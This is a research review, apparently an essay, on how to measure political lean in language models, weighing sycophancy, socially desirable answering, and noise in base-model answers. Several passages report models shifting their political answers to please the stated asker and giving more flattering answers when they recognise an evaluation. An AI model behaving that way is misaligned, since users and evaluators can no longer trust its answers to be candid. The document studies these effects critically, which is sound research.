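A single term can change a model's answer. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave ten models pairs of questions that differed only in a contested expression, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Switching the expression reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and in 4.2 per cent for the three closed ones. The paired terms don't always mean the same thing, so some models may have responded to the difference in meaning rather than to the kind of person who would ask the question.

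### The same questions from different askers

Törnberg and Schimmel tested the idea most directly by keeping the questions fixed and changing only what the asker said about themselves. In April 2026 they ran the test on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, all without a system prompt. They first gave each model 1,643 items from the Political Compass Test, the Pew typology quiz and the American Trends Panel, with no information about the asker. All six models leaned left on all three.

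They then reused 587 of the items. These were all the compass and typology items, plus the 500 panel items on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. Each item appeared once without an introduction and once after each of five introductory sentences. One was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another used the same wording for a progressive Democrat. The other three introduced the questioner as a university researcher who audits AI, a researcher at the progressive Center for American Progress, or a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation. The two phases together produced 30,990 responses.

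| Stated asker | Panel items on which the six models were closer to Democrats |
| --- | --- |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| None (default) | 70–77% |
| University researcher | within 5 points of each model's default |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker was a conservative Republican, every model's answers were closer to those of Republicans on most of the 500 items. On the Political Compass Test, which Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from about −1.07 to +0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.26 to +0.73. Only GPT-4o stayed left of centre, at −0.50. Random variation can't explain shifts this large, because the models usually chose the same letter every time when Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the main conditions.

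A model that expressed the same political position to everyone wouldn't produce these results. Neither would a model that fully followed OpenAI's guidance that only explicit instructions should override the default of objectivity.

However, a model could treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, which developers generally allow models to do. The Heritage Foundation condition is more useful here because its introduction gives only the asker's employer and research topic. It also moved answers to the right, though by less. Accommodating the asker therefore probably explains part of the shift, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that instruction-following contributes too.

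Models also accommodate users when writing open-ended responses. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on short invented news items in up to 200 words. In some conditions they described the user as a member of one of Pew's nine typology groups, and in others the user stated an opinion. Some models responded more to the description and others more to the opinion, so a model that resists one kind of political cue may still respond to another. When the prompt contained both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the shifts each produced alone.

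### How much room the models had to move

Törnberg and Schimmel found that models shifted their answers eight times as far towards a conservative asker as towards a progressive one. They take this as a sign that models already associate the default prompt with someone who wants left-wing answers, so a progressive introduction adds little. But any model whose default answers are on the left has less room to move further left, regardless of why it starts there.

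By default, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the items, which left only 23 to 30 per cent for a progressive asker to change. The progressive introduction produced roughly 40 to 70 per cent of that possible shift. The conservative introduction could change far more items, and it produced roughly 40 to 80 per cent of its possible shift. Most of the asymmetry disappears when each effect is measured as a share of the shift that was possible.

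The eightfold ratio also depends on how closeness is measured. It compares how far the models' answers moved towards Republicans' answers (0.081) with how far they moved towards Democrats' (0.010). Because Democrats disagree with one another, even a model that always picks their most popular answer stays some distance from them, and agreeing more strongly with a progressive asker can't bring it any closer.

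The ratio is also unstable because the leftward shift is so small. It is about 13 in a statistical model from the same paper. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the progressive introduction had no effect on the distance to Democrats, so there was no meaningful ratio.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added short user biographies to questions from national election surveys. Every model with enough usable answers shifted its answers left for a user described as liberal and right for one described as conservative. The user's stated ideology had a much larger effect than their race, gender, age or education.

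Törnberg and Schimmel also found that models with a stronger left-wing lean by default moved further right for a conservative asker (r = 0.80). They argue that a model with a firm ideology should do the opposite and resist. But the correlation is partly built in, because the size of a shift is the difference between the default result and the new one:

shift = default lean − lean with a conservative asker

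A model with a high default lean will tend to have a large shift even if its default lean is unrelated to how it responds to conservatives. If the two leans were unrelated and varied equally between models, the expected correlation between default lean and shift would be about 0.71. This built-in correlation is probably smaller here, because the models' item shares differed much less by default than with a conservative asker. Still, the observed correlation comes from only six models, and its 95 per cent interval is about zero to 0.98. Even a firmly established correlation wouldn't explain why the default answers lean left.

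### Whom the models take the default asker to be

Törnberg and Schimmel tested this more directly. For the 30 most partisan panel items, they asked each model which option the person asking wanted to hear, and then asked for its own answer. When the prompt did not introduce the asker, the models guessed that the asker wanted the option Democrats favour in 75 per cent of cases and the option Republicans favour in 11 per cent. The Democratic figure rose to 87 per cent with a progressive asker and fell to 19 per cent with a conservative one.

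This is the strongest support for the view, because it concerns the default prompt that most studies use. However, a model that has no information about the asker may guess the answer it would have given anyway. The two questions also came in the same prompt, so the guess could have influenced the answer that followed. A better test would ask them in separate conversations and use items on which the model usually gives the right-wing answer. If the model still named the left-wing answer as the one the asker wanted, it wouldn't be repeating its own answer.

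Törnberg and Schimmel also had the models describe the likely asker in their own words. Of 353 descriptions, 94 per cent mentioned a researcher, pollster or someone similar, and 91 per cent gave the multiple-choice format as the reason. The asker's average perceived ideology was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Törnberg and Schimmel call this slightly left of centre, but it is only 0.1 below the midpoint. The ratings barely reflect the left-wing reputation they suggest academics may have, and give a sycophantic model little reason to favour Democratic answers.

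Another experiment in the same paper is harder to reconcile with this view. It kept the same 30 items but changed the asker to an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework or a retiree with a postal survey.

| Stated asker | Average distance from Democrats' answers |
| --- | --- |
| Progressive Democrat | 0.19 |
| Student | 0.25 |
| None (default) | 0.26 |
| Ordinary American | 0.29 |
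| Retiree | 0.29 |
| Conservative Republican | 0.72 |

The answers barely changed when the questioner was a retiree. If the lean came mainly from accommodating an imagined academic, that change should have removed much of it. GPT-5 was a partial exception. Its distance rose from 0.17 to 0.32 when the questioner was an ordinary American, so the inferred questioner may matter more for some models than others.

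Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the default lean is real and don't claim that a neutral prompt would remove it. Their results show that a model's default score is a poor guide to the answers it will give a self-described conservative. The results are much weaker evidence that the model's inference about who is asking causes the default lean.

A politically moderate questioner could still seem to expect a left-wing answer if most people consider that answer polite. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, describe sycophancy as seeking a particular user's approval, and socially desirable responding as its counterpart for broad social norms. A model that follows broad norms would give a retiree and a researcher much the same answers.

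### Acceptable answers on personality tests

The first evidence that language models give socially desirable answers came from personality tests. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a questionnaire with 100 statements about five traits. People generally want to score high on some of these traits, such as conscientiousness, and low on others, such as neuroticism. The researchers varied how many statements a model saw at once, from one to 20, and started a new conversation for each batch.

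GPT-4's answers became more flattering as the batches of questions grew. Its average conscientiousness score on a five-point scale rose from 3.25 with batches of one to 4.20 with batches of 20, while its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average change was 1.2 times the standard deviation among people, a very large effect. Every other model shifted in the same direction, though Llama 2 shifted only slightly.

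Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to signs that the model is being evaluated. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from only five statements more than 90 per cent of the time. When GPT-4 was given a single statement, telling it that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect as presenting five statements together. Reversing the wording of every statement roughly halved the shift, so a tendency to agree may contribute but can't explain all of it.

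The same experiment would be easy to run on a political questionnaire. Törnberg and Schimmel presented their items one at a time, the condition in which GPT-4 gave its least flattering answers on the personality test. If political answers follow the same pattern, presenting more items at once should increase the left-wing lean wherever the acceptable answer is the left-wing one. But a model may already recognize a single political item as part of a survey, and then adding more would make little difference.

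Okada and colleagues measured how far newer models can distort the results of a personality test, then tried to prevent the distortion. They asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play 50 invented personalities. Each model answered once after being told to be honest and once after being told to make a really good impression. When the models rated statements one by one, the second instruction produced a significant shift towards the flattering answer in all 45 combinations of model and trait.

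The researchers then paired statements that were about equally flattering and asked which one described the personality better. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. With this format, the models' answers generally matched their assigned personalities only slightly less closely.

Telling models to make a good impression shows what they can do on request, but not how much they do it unprompted. Okada and colleagues also left out the two statements about voting, so their results cover only personality. Their method is still useful for political surveys because it can help distinguish whether a model chooses a statement for its content or for how good it sounds.

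### When the acceptable answer is the left-wing one

If models habitually gave acceptable answers, they would show a political lean if those answers tended to fall on one side. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) provide evidence that such answers do in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*. They had Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini answer ten questions from a 2020 American election survey as 5,441 simulated respondents, each with a profile that included age, race, ideology and party.

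Five people had first marked which answer to each question would make a respondent look good to others. On spending for government help with health insurance, for example, they chose "increase." They agreed on a desirable answer for nine of the ten questions. On all nine, liberals in the real survey were closer to that answer than conservatives. The same was true of all eight questions with a desirable answer in a second survey, which covered the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain.

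All three models chose the desirable answers more than the real respondents did. The average excess was 0.22 for the smaller Llama model, 0.12 for the larger one and 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini, on a scale from −1 to +1.

The overlap between desirable and left-wing answers depends partly on who judged which answers were desirable. Three of the five annotators helped write the study, and only two had been partly educated in the United States. All five initially agreed on seven of the ten American questions, and they settled two more after discussion. Annotators from rural Texas might have labeled some questions differently. The labels also describe what looks good to people in general, but conservatives may seek approval from other conservatives.

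Training an assistant to be considerate could produce this pattern without any political aim. In an open answer about immigration or welfare, the assistant can be considerate and still present both sides. A forced-choice question makes it pick one option, and if it picks the more considerate one and the survey codes that as left-wing, its score moves left.

The Political Compass Test has several propositions that would have this effect. By a rough count, at least six of its right-coded propositions demean or restrict a group of people. One is "Our race has many superior qualities, compared with other races", another is "No one can feel naturally homosexual", and others concern disabled people, immigrants and mothers. Under the scoring rule that Törnberg and Schimmel used, strong disagreement with a right-coded proposition counts as −2. A model that strongly disagreed with all six and came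 out even on the rest would score

(6 × −2) / 62 = −12 / 62 ≈ −0.19

The six models' default scores ranged from −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick to −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six propositions could therefore account for nearly half of the smallest lean but only about a sixth of the largest. The habit could explain the rest only if it extended to economic propositions, such as whether the rich are too highly taxed, where it is less obvious that one answer is more polite.

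### Separating acceptable answers from a political lean

A model that gives acceptable answers does lean left on a survey whose acceptable answers are mostly left-wing. The harder question is whether it would also favour the left where acceptability doesn't point that way. The explanations make different predictions:

| Test | The model adapts to the questioner | The model gives acceptable answers | The model favours left-wing positions |
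| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A retiree asks instead of a researcher | Moves towards the centre | Little change | Little change |
| Left- and right-wing options sound equally acceptable | Depends on the questioner | Lean disappears | Lean remains |
| The right-wing option sounds more acceptable | Depends on the questioner | Chooses the right-wing option | Chooses the left-wing option |

The results for the retiree count against the first explanation but don't distinguish between the other two. Some of the questions that Chapala and colleagues used divide liberals and conservatives much more than others, which allows a rough comparison. The middle column below shows how much closer liberals were than conservatives to the desirable answer, where 1 is the largest possible difference. The last column shows how much more GPT-4.1 mini favoured that answer than respondents as a whole did.

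| Topic | Liberal–conservative difference | GPT-4.1 mini's excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income inequality | 0.60 | +0.22 |
| Gun regulation | 0.58 | +0.05 |
| Health insurance | 0.56 | +0.20 |
| Climate change | 0.49 | +0.09 |
| Refugees | 0.47 | about +0.29 |
| Gay marriage | 0.47 | +0.15 |
| Racial diversity | 0.44 | +0.43 |
| Drug addiction | 0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gender roles | 0.05 | −0.05 |

(The refugee figure comes from subtracting the other values from the published average.)

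GPT-4.1 mini had one of its largest excesses on drug addiction, where most conservatives also favour the desirable answer, and almost none on guns. The two Llama models also clearly exceeded people on drug addiction. On guns, the smaller Llama model favoured the left-wing answer less than people did, and the larger one roughly matched them. These results fit a habit of giving acceptable answers better than a general preference for the left, which should produce the largest excess on the most divisive questions. But GPT-4.1 mini's result on gender roles, the least divisive question, doesn't fit this pattern, and nine questions are too few to settle the matter. The models were also playing assigned respondents, so their errors may reflect poor imitation as well as their usual tendencies.

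When Chapala and colleagues asked how "this respondent" would answer instead of addressing the model as the respondent, the smaller Llama model's average distance from the human results fell from 0.31 to 0.25 and GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 0.20 to about 0.16. The larger Llama model showed no clear improvement. The new wording may have made the question seem less like an evaluation, but it may also have reduced sycophancy or turned a role-playing task into a prediction task, and we can't tell from the study which of these caused the improvement.

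Promising GPT-4.1 mini that nobody would judge its answers increased its distance by 0.065. Survey researchers use such promises because they reduce the pressure on people to conform. The model may have treated the mention of judgement as another sign that it was being evaluated, though Chapala and colleagues didn't test this. Either way, methods that make people more candid won't necessarily work on a language model.

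Less direct questions can also help separate the explanations. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) had people and 11 language models rate invented rental applicants. The people rated transgender applicants about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale than otherwise similar men who weren't transgender. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B did much the same, but the post-trained version rated transgender applicants 0.05 points higher. On ambiguous questions from another test, post-trained models still tended to choose stereotyped answers, especially about age, although the bias was small for gender identity and race.

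Weeber and colleagues suggest that explicit mentions of a group trigger favourable answers learned in post-training. They call this a hypothesis because they didn't train any models to test it. If the same were true of politics, a model's lean would appear when a survey names a sensitive issue and fade in tasks where the issue is less obvious. But the conversational models Rozado tested also leaned left in their word choice and in how favourably they wrote about public figures. That suggests the lean is more than a way of answering surveys, unless training for acceptable answers also shapes ordinary text.

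Okada and colleagues' matched pairs would provide a cleaner test. A political version might have models choose whether it is more important to help poor families or to protect neighbourhoods from crime, two aims that most people would be comfortable endorsing. The survey would also need items on which the right-wing answer is more acceptable, perhaps about respect for police officers or military veterans. Both Democrats and Republicans would have to rate the options beforehand, because a pair that sounds evenly matched to one party may not to the other.

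## Do base models have no lean, or are their answers only noise?

The data view and the post-training view both rely on tests of base models, and those tests have given different results. The base version of Olmo 3 leaned left on European policy statements, while the base versions of Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3 scored near the centre on American survey questions. A score near the centre can mean that a base model favours neither side, or that its answers have so little to do with the questions that no lean could show up. In the second case, post-training might seem to create a lean when it only made an existing one measurable.

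### Why base models answer surveys badly

A base model only continues text, so it may not answer a survey question. To get an answer, researchers can end the prompt with a phrase such as "I select the answer:", or read only the probabilities of the option letters. Both methods produce more usable answers, but neither ensures that the answer depends on the question.

A base model's answers may instead depend on the format. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case in which, even with worked examples in the prompt, the base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 items and the post-trained version answered "no" to 1,156. The base version also received the highest bias score in the comparison, 50.8, while no Llama model scored above 29. That score can't reflect a political preference, because the model gave the same answer to every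 item.

These habits also differ between models. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), changing the order of the options moved the answers of Llama 2 7B by about 25 points and those of Llama 2 13B by about 46. The smaller model was very slightly biased toward agreeing with statements, while the larger one was biased toward disagreeing by about 12 points. Researchers therefore can't apply the same correction for agreement to every base model's score.

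### How noise shrinks a lean

Suppose that a fraction p of a model's answers depend on what the questions say, and that the rest are random. Random answers average zero, so

measured lean = p × true lean

On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), a true lean of −0.6 is measured as −0.12 if p is 0.2. If post-training raises p to 0.95 and changes nothing else, the measured lean becomes −0.57. A before-and-after comparison would then show a large shift to the left, even though the model's political tendencies had not changed.

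A lean of −0.12 is also easy to miss, because random answers to a 62-item test typically produce a score 0.13 from zero. About 280 answers would be needed to put a lean of −0.12 two standard deviations from zero. More runs make the measurement more precise, but they still measure the diluted lean.

Habits can do more than shrink a lean. If the remaining answers average b instead of zero, the formula becomes

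measured lean = p × true lean + (1 − p) × b

Constant agreement scores about +0.26 on the Political Compass Test under Törnberg and Schimmel's coding, which runs from −2 to +2. A base model with a true lean of −0.6 on that scale, p of 0.2 and a habit of agreeing otherwise would score

0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.26 ≈ +0.09

It would appear slightly right of centre.

### Incoherent answers on political quizzes

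Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. He also simulated a respondent who picked answers at random. The conversational models mostly scored left of centre, while the base models scored near the centre and were mostly indistinguishable from the random respondent.

About 42 per cent of the base models' replies were invalid, compared with 11 per cent for the conversational models. The rate rose to 60 per cent when Rozado removed the phrase that asked for an answer, lowered the randomness of the output and allowed longer replies. He repeated each failed question up to ten times, so most questions probably got an answer, though not necessarily a meaningful one.

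Another model, GPT-3.5, matched each reply to one of the test's options. On a sample of replies, Rozado's own classifications agreed with GPT-3.5's 93 per cent of the time for conversational models but 56 per cent of the time for base models, with a kappa of only 0.41. Misclassification would make a lean look smaller even if the replies were sound. If GPT-3.5 classified 41 per cent of replies correctly and assigned the rest at random, a true lean of −0.6 would shrink to about −0.25.

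Rozado rightly calls the base-model results inconclusive, because his data fit a centrist base model about as well as a left-leaning one whose answers are too noisy to show its lean.

### Answers that barely change with the question

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a government survey covering topics such as work, health insurance and family. They recorded the probability of each option letter to avoid incoherent replies. They averaged the results over every possible order of the options, or a large sample of orders, to cancel out any preference for a letter or position.

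After this correction, the base models' answers were close to uniformly random on every question, regardless of model size. The balance of real answers varies much more from question to question. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, for example, but nearly all answer "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. A base model that reproduced the public's answers should split almost evenly on the first question and answer mostly "No" on the second. The base models' answers were about equally balanced on both, so an evenly divided public can't explain that balance.

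Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that in opinion polls, including Pew's American Trends Panel, models' answers seemed closest to those of whichever groups gave the most evenly spread answers. Suppose that 80 per cent of liberals, 50 per cent of moderates and 20 per cent of conservatives choose the first of two options. A model that picks either option with equal probability matches the moderates perfectly and is equally far from the other two groups. In the Pew data, moderates had the most evenly spread answers of the ideological groups. So when Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were closest to moderates, they may have been measuring randomness.

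Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberals after post-training could be an artefact too. This explanation is less convincing for newer models. The post-trained versions of Qwen, Falcon and Llama that Aldahoul and colleagues tested gave conservative answers to at most 20 per cent of the questions, even though the researchers combined results from both orders of the options.

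Averaging over orders removes a false lean caused by the layout, but it doesn't restore a real lean hidden by a strong letter preference. Suppose a model favours the left-wing option by odds of 3 to 2, and the letter A multiplies an option's odds by 50. The left-wing option gets 98.7 per cent of the probability when it is labelled A and 2.9 per cent when it is labelled B. The average is 50.8 per cent, so the model's answers look random.

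The preference is still present in the probabilities. The odds for the left-wing option are 75 to 1 in one order and 0.03 to 1 in the other, and their geometric mean is

√(75 × 0.03) = 1.5

which is the original 3 to 2. This works only if the letter preference really acts as a constant multiplier. But it shows that a base model's averaged answers can be nearly uniform while its probabilities still contain a political tendency.

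### What a check on option order can rule out

Aldahoul and colleagues screened their base models more carefully than most. They excluded Mistral Nemo because it always chose the first option. The other base models gave the same most frequent answer in both orders of the options on more than 85 per cent of questions.

On this check, a model that always picked the first option would have zero agreement, and one that picked at random would have about 50 per cent. If a share q of the answers is fixed and the rest are random, agreement is (1 + q) / 2. Agreement of 85 per cent therefore means that about 70 per cent of the answers are fixed by something other than chance or position.

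This allows a rough test of the dilution explanation. Each lean below is the share of conservative answers minus the share of liberal ones, calculated from percentages that Aldahoul and colleagues report for the 2022 questions. The last column shows how small p would have to be if the base model had the same true lean as the post-trained version.

| Model | Base lean | Post-trained lean | p needed |
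| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.08 | −0.60 | 0.13 |
| Falcon 3 | −0.26 | −0.60 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.48 | −0.66 | 0.73 |

Random answers could explain all of Llama's shift, since p would only have to be 0.73. They can't explain Qwen's or Falcon's, because far too many of those models' answers stayed the same when the order changed.

But an answer can be stable without being political. A model that says "Support" to everything would pass the check with 100 per cent agreement between the two orders. Its share of conservative answers would depend on how many questions had "Support" as the conservative answer. If 46 per cent did, its share would match the Qwen base model's. A model that reacted to some incidental word in each question would also pass.

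The same doubt applies to Aldahoul and colleagues' description of the base models as politically inconsistent, with a near-even mix of liberal and conservative positions in two of the three. They suggest that post-training gives a model "a more internally coherent profile". But a tendency to answer "Support" could produce that mix on a reasonably balanced questionnaire, even if the base models had no political positions for post-training to organise.

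A simple way to detect the habit is to separate the liberal proposals from the conservative ones. A left-leaning model should support most of the liberal proposals and oppose most of the conservative ones, whereas a model with the habit would support both about equally often. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, made a comparison like this with proposals from Swiss referendums. Two of the models he tested voted "Nein" (no) on 83 to 94 per cent of proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, so he attributes their votes to an aversion to change. He wasn't studying base models, but the same comparison would work for them.

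### Reversed statements

A questionnaire can include this comparison by adding reversed versions of its statements. Ceron and colleagues tested three base models this way, with prompts written as text to be continued. They found only weak stances, which they attribute to the models' inability to follow instructions. Pythia had no significant stance on four of the eight policy issues, and Falcon2 and the Olmo 3 base model each had none on two.

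On the issues where the Olmo 3 base model took a stance, it leaned the same way as the post-trained versions, but less firmly. Dilution would explain this, because noise should weaken every stance without changing its direction. A real but faint lean in the base model that post-training strengthened would also explain it. Chance alone is unlikely to have produced matching directions on so many issues.

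A tendency to agree is harder to rule out completely, because four of the six wordings of each statement keep its meaning and only two reverse it. If all six count equally, a model that always agreed would score (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33, in favour of each original statement. But always agreeing would produce the Olmo 3 pattern only if the original statements mostly favoured welfare and environmental protection and opposed free markets and limits on migration. The Olmo 3 result is therefore fairly good evidence of a real left-wing tendency in one base model.

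A near-zero score on a balanced test is harder to interpret. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) rearranged the answer options on the Political Compass Test so that answers unrelated to the propositions would average out near the centre. It therefore treats a small lean mainly as a sign that a model's answers contain little political information. The left-libertarian lean appeared mostly in larger post-trained models that handled the propositions reliably, which suggests noise can hide a lean even after post-training. Noise could equally be hiding a lean in the base models that Faulborn and colleagues scored near zero with their own reversed statements.

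### Measuring the noise and reading the probabilities

A researcher could estimate p by mixing in simple factual statements in the same format, half of them true and half false. If a model responds to the content of a fraction p of these statements and guesses the rest, its accuracy is (1 + p) / 2. An accuracy of 60 per cent would imply that p is 0.2, and dividing a measured lean of −0.12 by 0.2 would give an estimated true lean of −0.6. This estimate would be rough, because p may be higher for factual statements than for policy proposals, and when p is low, a small error in it changes the estimated lean a lot.

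Worked examples can raise p by showing a base model what an answer looks like, but they can also change what the researcher is measuring. If the examples include liberal answers, the model may continue as a liberal respondent. Examples about food or sport, with the answers spread evenly over the options, would carry less political information. Examples don't always help, as the OLMo result shows, but the Llama base models in the same study did use both answers.

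The probabilities from those Llama models show why counting only the most probable answer can mislead. Llama 70B's base version gave "yes" an average probability of 55 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 9 points, so the two answers were close to equally likely on most items. Yet "yes" was the more probable answer on 860 of the 1,222 items, or 70 per cent. Counting answers this way makes a slight preference for one word look strong. It could also exaggerate a slight political preference, so studies of base models should report the probabilities as well.

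### Free continuations and internal states

Open-ended text suits base models better than quizzes because they were trained to continue text. A researcher can give a model an unfinished sentence about a policy, sample many endings and have people or a classifier mark which side each ending favors. Rozado's later study found a mild left-wing lean in base models' free text but not in their quiz answers, which supports the idea that quizzes miss part of the lean. Even in free text, the conversational models leaned further left.

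The opening words matter in such tests because a base model can take on the voice of the organisation it is writing about, as Tam's prompts about the Heritage Foundation and the ACLU showed. It may lean differently in each kind of document it can imitate. Any single figure is then an average over the openings the researcher chose, and a fair test needs many openings that don't suggest a particular writer.

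Probes don't rely on the model's answers, and Laubrock's results for true and false statements suggest that they can work even on base models that answer poorly. For politics, researchers would need to train the probe on the base model, which Tam did not do. They could then compare the probe's scores on neutral openings with the sides the model takes when it continues them. Without this comparison, a probe would show only that the model can distinguish the parties' text, not that it favours either party.

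## What happens when a neutral answer is allowed or removed

If neutrality is a rule about how a model presents its answers, the model should hedge on contested questions when the format allows it and take sides when the format doesn't. Researchers can test this by asking the same questions and changing which answers they permit. Drawing conclusions about the model from the side it then takes is harder.

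### Removing the instruction to choose

Röttger and colleagues found 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test by February 2024. Ten of those studies instructed the models to pick one of the test's four options, and one of the ten described this instruction as letting a model show its "inherent biases".

Röttger and colleagues asked ten post-trained models for an opinion on each of the 62 propositions, listing the four options but not requiring the model to pick one. They repeated the test with four instructions of increasing force. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest included a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die.

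| Model | Picked an option without the instruction | Response to the instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, two versions | 0% | Almost never picked an option |
| GPT-3.5, two versions | 0% and 1.6% | Picked one at least 80.6% of the time |
| Zephyr 7B | 0% | Complied most with the mildest instruction |
| Llama 2, three sizes | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions but not with threats |
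| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Complied most with the mildest instruction |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | Always picked an option |

When the ten models weren't forced to choose, on average more than three quarters of their replies picked no option. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of these replies. In 95 of them the model said it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides. Only six were plain refusals. Twenty-two argued for only one side, so at least 17 replies did so while also disclaiming an opinion. A disclaimer therefore doesn't reliably indicate that the rest of a reply is balanced.

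The prediction holds for GPT-3.5, which hedged on almost every question until the prompt instructed it not to, but fails for GPT-4, which stayed neutral even when the prompt ruled out neutral answers. A presentation rule can evidently be strict enough to override a forced-choice format, and the test then produces no score.

The newer version of GPT-3.5 is the most useful case here, because almost all its forced answers concern propositions on which it had declined to choose. Röttger and colleagues worded the question in ten slightly different ways, such as asking for its "view" instead of its "opinion". The model switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions and stayed on the same side for the other 39. Random choices would almost never fall on the same side all ten times, so many of the forced answers were steady. The model's overall score was less steady, moving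 by more than the distance between the test's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, though it stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under every wording.

### Open answers that still had to take a side

In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues dropped the answer options and asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral v0.1 to, for example, write a blog post or speak on a podcast. The prompt still told the model to take a clear stance for or against the proposition, so the experiment shows the effect of removing the options while still requiring the model to pick a side.

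GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any. A political preference would have produced switches in both directions, because agreement is the left-wing answer to some propositions and the right-wing answer to others. More likely, the list of options made the models readier to agree, or the request for an essay made them readier to disagree. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues included open answers in their study partly because agree/disagree scales can inflate agreement.

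Röttger and colleagues report that the open answers were more right-wing on economics and more libertarian on social questions, but their percentages are based on very few propositions. On economics, 4 of GPT-3.5's 6 changes and 7 of Mistral's 10 were to the right, which could easily be chance. On social questions, 11 of GPT-3.5's 13 changes and 9 of Mistral's 13 were in the libertarian direction. Under Törnberg and Schimmel's coding, disagreement is the libertarian answer to 25 of the 35 coded social propositions, so switching to disagreement on 13 of them at random would produce about nine libertarian changes.

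Between 20 and 39 of GPT-3.5's 62 forced answers stayed the same in both the rewordings and the essays, and the rest changed with how the researchers asked.

### What newer models do with a neutral option

Newer models are much more willing to pick from a list. In May 2026, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 70-item quiz similar to the Political Compass Test (*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*). The models had to reply with one of five labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a neutral label in the middle. Only ten of the 63,700 answers remained unusable after one retry.

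When the prompt gave the models no political role, they chose the neutral label 37.93 per cent of the time on average. The rate varied widely between models, from 6.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 81.6 per cent for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Qwen's rate is consistent with a neutrality norm, though models can choose a middle label for other reasons too. Gemini's rate is far lower than we would expect under such a norm.

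Bućan and colleagues then replaced the system prompt with descriptions of 12 political characters, each 70 to 250 words long and phrased as "You believe...". The share of neutral answers fell to 1.92 per cent when the models played a revolutionary economic leftist, and to below 1 per cent when they played the most extreme authoritarian and libertarian characters.

These figures show that models stop being neutral when someone gives them a partisan role, which OpenAI's guidance, for example, generally permits. They don't show what happens when the neutral label is removed, because it was available throughout. They also can't reveal the model's own preference, because the character description supplies one. A model with no political tendencies that was good at following instructions would have produced the same drop.

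In a smaller check in the same study, Bućan and colleagues told DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 that it could refuse any item, and it refused 5 out of 420. This check has a related limit, because the model was playing extreme political characters and refusing to answer a political question would have been out of character. A more informative test would let the model refuse without assigning it a character.

### Answering as a language model

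Aldahoul and colleagues changed the role in the opposite direction by asking models to answer survey questions "as an LLM" instead of as an American voter. The refusals that followed, mentioned earlier, are close to what we would expect if neutrality is a rule of presentation, because the questions stayed the same and the new prompt removed only the role that had let the models answer.

The models that still answered probably changed sides even less often than their average kappa suggests, because Aldahoul and colleagues counted a refusal as a separate kind of answer, which lowered the figure.

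However, the average covers only 33 of the 43 models. The other ten took a side on fewer than half of the questions under at least one of the prompts. The average therefore probably omits some of the models that the rule affects most, and their few remaining answers are weak evidence of what they would choose if they had to.

### Insisting, and arguing instead of asking

A questionnaire normally asks each question once, whereas a person can insist. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had a simulated user talk to 13 models for five turns about each of 38 claims. The conversations were in Brazilian Portuguese, and the claims covered political, economic, scientific and philosophical subjects. (Most of the researchers work at Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company that tested two of its own models alongside the others.)

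Claude Opus 4.6 played the user. In direct conversations, it asked for the assistant's opinion and pressed harder with each turn, and by the third turn it demanded that the assistant pick a side. In indirect conversations, it debated the claim and never asked for an opinion. It held each conversation three times, once each as a supporter of the claim, an opponent and an undecided user. Qwen3.5-397B then judged whether the assistant's final reply agreed, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused.

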